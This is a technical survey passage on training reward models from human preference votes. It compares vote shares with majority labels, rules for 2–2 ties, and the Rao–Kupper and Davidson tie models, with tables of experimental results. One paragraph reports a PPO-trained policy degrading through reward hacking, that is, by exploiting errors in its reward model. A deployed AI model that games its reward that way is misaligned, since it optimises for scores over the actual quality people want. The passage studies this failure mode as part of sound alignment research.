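The same paper gives a reason to keep the vote share. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a language model that always writes the majority's choice never writes the one the other two prefer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to write the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. This requires a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' rewards, which a reward model trained on the votes has. Training on majority labels would make the gap too wide.

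### Tests on language-model preferences

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, once on vote shares and once on majority labels. They counted a declared tie as half a vote for each response and dropped pairs with a vote share of exactly one half.

The table shows results on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

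| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, vote share | Accuracy, majority label | Brier score, vote share | Brier score, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Which kind of label gives higher accuracy varies by benchmark. With MultiPref, majority labels scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench and about 2 points lower on PPE-P. One possible reason is that RewardBench pairs have known correct answers, so confident predictions are usually safe, whereas PPE-P consists of human preferences, which are harder to predict.

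On PPE-P, both models trained on majority labels picked the right response more than half the time, but they were so overconfident that their Brier scores were worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. The model trained on HelpSteer3's vote shares had the same problem to a lesser degree. MultiPref is the better test of the difference between vote shares and majority labels, because HelpSteer3's filter removes most divided panels and so makes the two usually identical.

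Fang and colleagues also found that training on vote shares produced narrower gaps than training on majority labels, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found lower confidence after training on every vote.

Meta ran a related experiment while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging, then built three training sets. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second all three votes on every pair, and the third one randomly chosen vote per pair. They trained a pointwise reward model, which scores each reply separately, and a pairwise reward model, which reads both replies together.

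| Training data | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pointwise, single test votes | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, single test votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 60.6% |
| All three votes | 70.6% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| One random vote | 71.0% | 60.2% | 72.5% | 60.7% |

The three training sets gave accuracies within a percentage point of one another on unanimous test pairs. Filtering out disagreement did not noticeably help, and neither did using all three votes instead of one. The experiment did not include majority labels or soft labels, and it measured only accuracy, which would not show that training on unanimous pairs widens the gaps.

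The single-vote tests hardly detected any improvement from training. Nie and colleagues conclude that single votes are too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved. If people split 60–40 on a pair, even a perfect model can predict a random person's vote only 60% of the time. The researchers also caution that engagement is subjective, and that tasks that require factual precision may need stricter agreement.

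An older experiment, by Gooding and Mansoor in 2023, varied which pairs went into the training set. They took four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI summarization data. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, one had a mix of agreement levels like that of the full dataset, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

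The mixed set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that training on both easy and difficult comparisons helps a model. But the random set had a similar mixture of agreement levels, so some of the difference between the mixed-set and random-set models may be due to chance.

They also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table uses the most accurate version of each model.

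| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set was best for coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set was much better for factual consistency. Filtering by agreement may therefore change which qualities the reward model recognizes, as well as how noisy its training labels are. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

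### What inflated gaps do to a policy

Multiplying every reward gap by the same positive number does not change which response has the highest reward, but it does change the policy, the language model that a developer trains against the reward model. If g is the reward gap between A and B and β is the penalty coefficient, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(g/β). Doubling every gap therefore has the same effect as halving β.

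If β is 1 and the original model writes A and B equally often, the best policy writes A 60% of the time with the correct gap of 0.41. With gaps learned from majority labels, it writes A 68% of the time for panels of five and 71% for panels of seven.

The effect can be much larger when β is small. At β = 0.05, the gap from panels of five multiplies the odds of writing A by about 4.5 million, compared with 3,300 for the correct gap. If the original model was 100,000 times as likely to write B as A, the best policy would write A about 3% of the time with the correct gap and 98% of the time with the inflated one. Hiring more annotators could therefore be enough for a 60% majority to overturn a strong tendency of the original model.

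A developer who chooses β by checking the resulting policy would compensate for much of this inflation. But no single β can correct every gap, because the inflation is greater for lopsided pairs and larger panels.

Inflated gaps also give the preference reward too much weight relative to other rewards. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but A is longer and the developer subtracts 0.5 for length. The reward gap that matches a 60% preference is 0.41, so B has the higher total reward. Training on majority labels from panels of five widens the gap to 0.77, and A then has the higher total.

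Optimizing too hard against a reward model can make the policy worse even as its scores improve. On user conversations, the reward model scored replies from one version of Meta's character chatbot higher than those from the previous version about 71% of the time, but a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and now try to keep that rate below 65%. They do not link the problem to the type of label, but inflated reward gaps with an unchanged β would also push a policy toward overfitting.

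Fang and colleagues also used their MultiPref reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward model. When they used the same reward models only to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the vote-share and majority-label models performed similarly.

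This would be expected if the inflated gaps were the problem, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. A reward model that was not trained on majority labels, and that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, led to a similar decline under PPO. Rescaling the rewards to the same average gap, or tuning β separately for each reward model, would show whether majority labels do any harm beyond making the gaps too wide.

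## What to do with a 2–2 tie

A panel of four often splits 2–2, which leaves the pair without a majority label. AlpacaFarm and MultiPref both have four votes per pair, so a developer who trains on majority labels from either dataset needs a rule for these ties. The developer can drop the pair, toss a coin or label the responses as equally good. An even split is only weak evidence that the responses are equal, though labelling them that way may look like the most faithful option.

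### How often unequal responses split a panel

If a share p of the population prefers A, a panel of four splits evenly with probability 6p²(1 − p)².

| Population share preferring A | Chance of a 2–2 vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 34.6% |
| 70% | 26.5% |
| 80% | 15.4% |
| 90% | 4.9% |

A 2–2 vote is only 1.4 times as likely when the population is evenly divided as when 70% prefer A. Under the uniform prior, a 2–2 vote lowers the probability that at least 60% of people prefer one of the responses from 80% to 63%, and the probability that at least 70% do from 60% to 33%. The exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.07 to 0.93.

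Most equal pairs don't produce a 2–2 split. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators who see no difference choose at random when they have no tie option. Four such annotators would split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time, split 3–1 half the time, and all agree the remaining 12.5%.

Recording every 2–2 vote as a tie can therefore hide a clear preference. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, divided twelve annotators into three panels of four. A panel that split evenly recorded a tie, and the final label was the one at least two panels shared. If one panel votes 4–0 for A and the other two split 2–2, the final label is a tie, although the annotators favoured A by 8 votes to 4.

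### What a declared tie means

A declared tie is more direct evidence of equality than a 2–2 split because the annotator compared the responses and reported no preference. Suppose annotators declare a tie 30% of the time when two responses are equally good and 10% of the time when one is better. Each declared tie then triples the odds that the responses are equally good, and four independent ones multiply those odds by 81.

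The wording of the tie option matters, however. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips and could answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers gave the first answer a label of 0.5 and left the second out of the training data. Many later scales combine the two answers, such as the one Meta used for Llama 2, which had a "negligibly better/unsure" option.

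Some annotators declare ties more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined declared ties in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes. They were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, but had almost no relation to how close the two models' overall ratings were. Ignoring ties when updating those ratings made predictions of later votes 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms.

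*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a stronger relation in another set of Chatbot Arena votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% for model pairs with many votes, but 21.1% for pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Neither study measured how close the individual responses were.

Neither result is a reason to avoid labelling a declared tie 0.5. Two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question correctly, and their responses may then be equally good. The tie correctly describes the responses, which are what a reward model scores, even though it is misleading evidence about the models' abilities.

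Inferring a tie from separate ratings is riskier, because two items with the same rating can still differ in quality. When they built HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated videos, accuracy fell when two videos were treated as tied because annotators had separately marked both as bad.

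A developer can count a declared tie as half a vote for each response, as Fang and colleagues do. Two votes for A and two declared ties then give A a share of 0.75, the same as a 3–1 vote. But four declared ties give A a share of 0.5, the same as a 2–2 split, so this method loses the distinction between annotators who saw no winner and annotators who disagreed about the winner.

### Four tie rules and the gaps they produce

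To see what each rule does to a reward model, suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs that the network treats as similar. In each, 60% of people prefer A, so the correct reward gap is 0.41. Panels of four vote as follows:

| Votes for A and B | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 4–0 | 13.0% |
| 3–1 | 34.6% |
| 2–2 | 34.6% |
| 1–3 | 15.4% |
| 0–4 | 2.6% |

A has a majority on 47.5% of pairs and B on 17.9%. The learned gap is log(t/(1 − t)), where t is the average training target for A.

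- Dropping the ties leaves 65.4% of the pairs. A wins 47.5/65.4 of these, or 72.6%, which gives a gap of 0.98.
- Tossing a coin adds half the ties to A's total. The average target is 47.5% + 17.3% = 64.8%, and the gap is 0.61.
- Labelling ties 0.5 and majorities 1 or 0 gives the same average target, 64.8%, and the same gap of 0.61.
- Using the vote share throughout gives 3–1 votes a target of 0.75 and 1–3 votes a target of 0.25. The average target is 60%, and the gap is 0.41.

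| Rule | Gap when p = 60% | Gap when p = 80% | Standard error with 1,000 pairs, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties, keep majorities | 0.98 | 3.41 | 0.09 |
| Toss a coin | 0.61 | 2.15 | 0.07 |
| Label ties 0.5, majorities 1 or 0 | 0.61 | 2.15 | 0.05 |
| Vote share for every pair | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.03 |

The standard error measures how much the learned gap would typically vary between datasets of 1,000 pairs. A label of 0.5 is the average of the coin toss, so using it lowers the variance of each target from 0.228 to 0.142 without changing what the model learns on average. This makes 0.5 the better choice if the training code accepts soft labels.

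Labelling ties 0.5 leaves the learned gap too wide because the other splits still get majority labels. Rounding a 3–1 vote up to 1 adds 0.25 to A's target, and rounding a 1–3 vote down to 0 subtracts the same amount. Since 3–1 votes are more common, A's average target rises by 4.8 percentage points. Majority labels from panels of three would produce the same learned gap of 0.61.

Dropping ties does more damage because it selects pairs by their votes. On every dropped pair, 60% of the population preferred A, as on the others. The dropped votes were evenly divided, so the remaining votes make A look more popular than it is. This happens even with soft labels. If a developer drops 2–2 pairs but keeps a target of 0.75 for 3–1 votes, as Fang and colleagues' procedure does, the average target is 65.3% and the learned gap is 0.63.

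Dropping pairs that are known to be equal has no such effect. *RENEW* (2026) used simulated preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. Two predictions tied only if they had exactly the same error. Including these ties with a label of 0.5 reduced the baseline's error on the puzzle Sokoban from 0.115 to 0.086, but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The second change was well within the margins of error, and across all the environments tested, including ties had a small and inconsistent effect.

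Declared ties lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose 48% of annotators choose A, 32% choose B and 20% declare a tie. Dropping the ties gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41, while counting them as half votes gives A 58% and a gap of 0.32. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* measured how far the win rate for each pair of models in Chatbot Arena was from 50%. At the 10th percentile, the distance was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties counted as half votes, which raised the number of votes needed to detect the difference from 186 to 300.

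A developer could also ask a fifth annotator to break each 2–2 tie, but those pairs would then have a larger panel than the rest.

### How a label of 0.5 affects training

With a 0.5 label, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 0.5, where g is the current reward gap in A's favour. Training lowers the gap when this slope is positive.

| Current gap | Slope for a 0.5 label | Slope for a label naming A |
|---|---|---|
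| −1 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| 2 | +0.38 | −0.12 |
| 4 | +0.48 | −0.02 |

A tie has no immediate effect on a model that already scores the two responses equally, but it strongly affects a model that confidently prefers one. When the model scores A above B by 2, one tie offsets about three labels preferring A. When the gap is 4, one tie offsets about 27.

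Even a few ties can therefore limit the gap. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs are 0.5 and the rest all name A, the best gap is 2.94. Without the ties, training would keep widening the gap. The limit is useful if the ties reflect real uncertainty, but if they come from careless voting on pairs with a clear winner, they make the model less confident than it should be.

Ties also make the loss harder to interpret. The lowest possible loss on a 0.5 label is log 2, or 0.693, reached when the gap is zero. As *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out, a dataset with more ties has a higher minimum loss. Two tie rules can't be compared by their training losses, because a perfect model would have a different loss under each.

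### When ordinal labels are unbiased

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a general argument for keeping ties and other intermediate answers. Ordinal feedback means answers with an order, such as "worse", "same" and "better". They convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft label.

Their main assumption is that the labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label over the population equals p for every pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If the only labels are 0 and 1, 80% of annotators must answer 1 and the rest 0. If 0.5 is also allowed, 60% could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5, which also averages 0.8.

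Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so any two sets of labels with the same average on every pair give the same expected loss and, with unlimited data, lead to the same reward model. Finer labels have the advantage of varying less. In the example, the variance is 0.16 with two possible labels and 0.06 with three.

Liu and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. If a coarser label is a finer one plus extra randomness, as when a coin toss replaces a 0.5 with 0 or 1, the finer label never has a higher complexity. The theorem only compares these limits, so finer labels won't necessarily give a better model in every training run.

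The same reasoning explains why a 0.5 label is better than a coin toss for a 2–2 vote, but it does not justify combining 0.5 labels with majority labels. When p = 60%, the average target under that combination is 64.8%, which violates the unbiasedness assumption. Vote shares satisfy the assumption if the panel is a random sample of the population.

Counting an individual annotator's tie as 0.5 gives unbiased labels only if the annotators who declare ties would divide evenly when forced to choose. If 50% choose A, 20% choose B and 30% declare a tie, the average label is 0.65. But if two thirds of those who declared a tie would choose A when forced to, then p, the share of all annotators who would choose A, is 0.70.

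Liu and colleagues call their assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The example shows that errors can cancel when people estimate a quantity, but a preference scale doesn't usually ask for an estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest asking for one by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then be predicting other people's choices instead of reporting their own, and the study didn't test whether they could do this without bias.

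In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it arbitrary to choose the numbers by hand, and instead learn from the data how wide a reward gap corresponds to each answer. Reward models that give a tie its own probability take a similar approach.

### Experiments with simulated ties

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on about 77,000 pairs of responses, with labels simulated by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They rescaled the model's scores to make the preferences less lopsided, then treated its predicted probability for each pair as the true population share. They drew random labels whose average matched this share.

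The first experiment compared two labels (0 and 1), three labels (adding 0.5), five labels (adding 0.2 and 0.8) and the exact probabilities. The researchers trained two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, as reward models. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
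|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Three | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Adding the tie label raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3.5 points for both models, and going from three labels to five added less than a point. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were within the variation between runs.

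The experiment simulated unbiased labels, so it shows what ties can contribute when that central assumption holds. Finer labels also revealed more of the judgment of the larger model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Human annotators would not know the exact probability that the finer labels approximate.

The second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion with a tie label.

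| Tied pairs | Llama, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma, RewardBench accuracy | Llama, held-out loss | Gemma, held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves learning. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points in the mixed datasets, but accuracy on RewardBench rose in some cases and fell in others. Even replacing three quarters of the decisive labels with ties did little harm.

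The effect on the loss was much larger. Without ties, both models had a higher loss than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%, although they ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly. They were probably far too confident, perhaps because of how the researchers simulated the labels. If the larger model gave A a probability above one half, the three-label procedure could produce only 0.5 or 1. Removing the ties therefore left only labels that agreed with the larger model about the winner, so no contradictory labels limited the reward gaps.

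Real votes would still contain some contradictions after a developer dropped the ties, so the effect should be less extreme. But the direction is the same as in the four-rule example, where dropping ties produced the widest gap.

Models trained only on tied pairs learned nothing about which responses were better. Giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly, and both models ended with a loss of 0.6931, which is log 2. Their RewardBench accuracy fell below 50% because tiny differences between the rewards decided the order. A dataset therefore needs some decisive labels. The experiment gives little guidance on the best proportion, because no person declared any of these ties.

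### How tie rules change the labels in MultiPref

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha shows how much a tie rule can matter with human votes. Jha computed separate majority labels for MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts on each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, including pairs on which one chose a winner and the other declared a tie, so a tie rule determined about half of the expert labels.

Jha applied several rules to all 10,461 pairs and compared the expert labels with the crowd labels. The last row of the table covers only the 2,885 pairs on which each group agreed internally.

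| If two annotators in a group disagree | Expert and crowd labels differ | They name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A if either did, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A if either did, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Choose B if either did, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

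Changing only the tie rule moved the rate of opposite winners from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 2.5% and the 9.2% in the last row represent the same pairs, about 265, as shares of different totals. If every disagreement within a group counts as a tie, the two groups can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous.

The first rule raises the number to about 3,100, mostly by creating conflicts that the votes don't support. Suppose one expert chooses A, while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B. The rule makes A the experts' choice and B the crowd's choice, although three of the four annotators chose B.

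### Why model rankings hide the problem

Despite these differences, expert labels and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order under every rule but one. Each model's position depends only on its average result over about 3,500 comparisons, so a label that unfairly denies it a win on one pair can be offset by a label that gives it a win on another. The exception was the rule that favours A and otherwise records a tie. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, where labels favour B 1.78 times as often as A.

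The ranking was also stable because some of the models were far apart. Switching from expert to crowd labels typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, while the largest gap between neighbouring models was 11.1 points. The smallest gap was 0.8 points, and Jha estimates that those two models had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. For ten models evenly spaced over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank, assuming that each model's win rate shifts independently.

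Rankings built from many comparisons can be insensitive to how ties are counted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rated models using about 1.8 million comparisons, counting each tie as half a win for both sides. These ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with ratings from decisive votes alone. But the correlation would be the same if dropping ties had doubled every gap between ratings, so it can't show whether the gaps became too wide.

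Reward training lacks this protection because it uses the label on each pair and learns the size of the gap as well as its direction. In the four-rule example, A wins under every rule, so a ranking would look the same, but the reward gap ranges from 0.41 to 0.98. Training on many similar pairs averages out random mistakes, but not an error that a tie rule introduces in the same direction each time.

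Jha did not train any reward models and presents the effect on them as a conjecture. Jha recommends that datasets keep every annotator's label, which would also let a developer use the vote share instead of someone else's tie rule.

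## Reward models that treat a tie as an outcome of its own

A developer who keeps every annotator's label may find declared ties, which the Bradley–Terry model does not include as an outcome. The model gives A a probability of σ(g), where g is A's reward minus B's, and gives B the rest. These two probabilities always add up to 1, so the model gives a tie no chance, even when the responses are equally good and each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 0.5 label works around this by recording half a vote for each response. More than fifty years ago, statisticians instead added a tie to the model as a third outcome.

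### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published their model in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace it to the idea that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. The judge perceives the reward gap plus some random noise. If the perceived gap is above a threshold α, the judge chooses A. If it is below −α, the judge chooses B, and anything in between is a tie. With noise that follows the logistic curve, the probabilities are

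P(A) = σ(g − α)

P(B) = σ(−g − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

When α is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model remains.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from merits. A response's merit is e^r, where r is its reward, and under Bradley–Terry the chances of A and B are proportional to their merits. Davidson kept this rule and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two merits:

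P(A) : P(B) : P(tie) = e^r(A) : e^r(B) : δ√(e^r(A) × e^r(B))

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two equally good responses tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). They also note that the votes that aren't ties follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This is not true of the Rao–Kupper model.

The table uses α = log 3 and δ = 2, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both models.

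| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

The choice of model affects the size of the learned gap. Suppose a large group votes 48% for A, 42% for a tie and 11% for B. Rao–Kupper fits these votes with a gap of 1, and Davidson fits them with a gap of 1.47 and a δ of 1.8. Counting ties as half votes under Bradley–Terry gives a gap of 0.77. A developer can't use more votes on the same pair to choose between Rao–Kupper and Davidson, because both fit the three shares perfectly. The developer would have to check across many pairs how quickly ties become rarer as the gap widens.

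### How a tie trains the model

In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie is a constant multiplied by P(A) × P(B). The logarithm of that product is log P(A) + log P(B), whose slopes with respect to the gap are 1 − P(A) and −(1 − P(B)). For a declared tie, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

P(B) − P(A)

Training on a tie narrows the gap g between A's reward and B's, whichever response the model currently favours. If the gap is already zero, the tie has no effect. A 0.5 label under Bradley–Terry also pulls the gap towards zero, but with a strength of |σ(g) − 0.5|.

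| Current gap | Pull of a Rao–Kupper tie | Pull of a 0.5 label | Pull of a Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A tie narrows the reward gap between A and B most strongly in the Rao–Kupper model, but a vote for A also widens it more in that model. So at a gap of 2, one tie offsets 2.3 votes for A, compared with 3.2 under Bradley–Terry.

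Training the Davidson model with δ = 2 gives the same result as Bradley–Terry training with ties labelled 0.5, except that every gap is twice as wide. The model's probabilities are σ(g/2)² for A, σ(−g/2)² for B and 2σ(g/2)σ(−g/2) for a tie. These are the probabilities that two independent Bradley–Terry voters, each with half the gap g, both choose A, both choose B or disagree.

### Tie models in language-model training

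Chen and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimization (DPO), with the settings used in the tables above. None of their ties came from human judgments. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For summarization, the researchers first trained a model on all of OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. They then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie, even though annotators had originally chosen a winner. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

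When the researchers added ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with one response marked as the winner, translations and summaries got worse. The two tie models trained on the same pairs did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the original language model. Chen and colleagues explain that if people are evenly divided on a pair, the best policy keeps the original model's odds of writing one response instead of the other, so training on ties discourages unnecessary changes.

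They also tested whether the reward gaps could separate clear pairs from ties in new translations. The table shows results for the Rao–Kupper version at β = 0.1.

| Training data and method | Clear pairs recognized | Ties recognized | Standard deviation of gaps on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs, ordinary DPO | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| Clear pairs and ties, ordinary DPO | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Clear pairs and ties, Rao–Kupper | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

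Without ties in the training data, training with DPO often produced a strong preference for one of two nearly equal translations. The test was easier than one on real data would be, because it included only the most and least different pairs of translations.

The experiment doesn't compare against ordinary DPO with ties labelled 0.5. In DPO, the reward gap is β times the change in the log odds of writing A instead of B. The Davidson version with δ = 2 is therefore equivalent to DPO with 0.5 labels and half the β, apart from a factor of two in the loss. The experiment shows that labelling ties as wins does harm, but it can't show that a tie model is better than labelling them 0.5.

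*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, also from 2024, argues that forcing annotators to choose makes the learned reward gaps too small. If votes follow the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of log 3, and annotators who would have declared a tie choose at random, a true gap of 1 is learned as 0.77. The error can't exceed 0.51 at this threshold, but a higher threshold makes ties more common and the error larger.

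This result depends on the forced choices being random. In the threshold model, an annotator who declares a tie has still perceived a small difference. If annotators followed that difference when forced to choose, the votes would match the Bradley–Terry model and the learned gap would be exactly 1.

The paper's main experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. The dataset has no tie labels, so the researchers used two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with a Rao–Kupper version, on datasets with different proportions of ties. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the proportion of ties rose, and its advantage was clear when the dataset contained only ties.

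That last result is weak evidence about learning from ties. DPO normally starts with the trained model identical to the original, so every gap is zero, and a tie has no effect at a gap of zero. A model trained only on ties should therefore hardly change. It probably beat ordinary DPO because ordinary DPO had learned from arbitrary winners. The paper lists the lack of ties declared by people as its main limitation.

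*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used the Rao–Kupper model with a smaller threshold of 0.5, at which equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. Most of the ties in its data were pairs that GPT-4 had given equal quality scores. The method usually beat ordinary DPO, but its largest advantage with Mistral-7B on six benchmarks came when the training data contained no ties (71.0% against 66.2%). With 10% or 20% ties, the advantage was half a point or less. The threshold also changes how the model learns from decisive votes, since the loss for a vote for A is −log σ(g − α). This is the margin loss from *Llama 2* with the same margin for every pair, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to ties.

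### Results with ties that people declared

Guo and colleagues also trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, their method's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while ordinary DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, like their other test set, the sampling error on each figure would be about 1 percentage point. The result favours the tie model, but by little more than chance could produce.

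Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested a tie model, using generated videos. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, they hired professional annotators to judge 182,000 pairs of videos. The annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. A Rao–Kupper model put most ties near zero and kept wide gaps for decisive pairs. Its threshold was log 5, which gives equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie. Again, there was no comparison with a Bradley–Terry model trained with ties labelled 0.5.

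Other developers have since adopted the approach. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a video reward model with the same threshold and gives the same reason, that Bradley–Terry does not distinguish ties from clear preferences. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) runs a tournament between a language model's arguments, with ties allowed, and uses Rao–Kupper to convert the results into rewards for reinforcement learning.

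### Does a reward model need to predict ties?

In their paper on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to treat a tie as a separate outcome. A football forecaster needs the probability of a draw, but a reward model only has to supply scores for later training. They also object that a tie model adds a parameter to tune, and that extending it to a five-level scale would add two more. Their own method labels ties as 0.5 and needs no extra parameters.

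Reward models are trained on ties because ties influence the rewards, even though later training ignores the predicted probability of a tie. The extra parameter may not need much tuning, since Guo and colleagues found that performance changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

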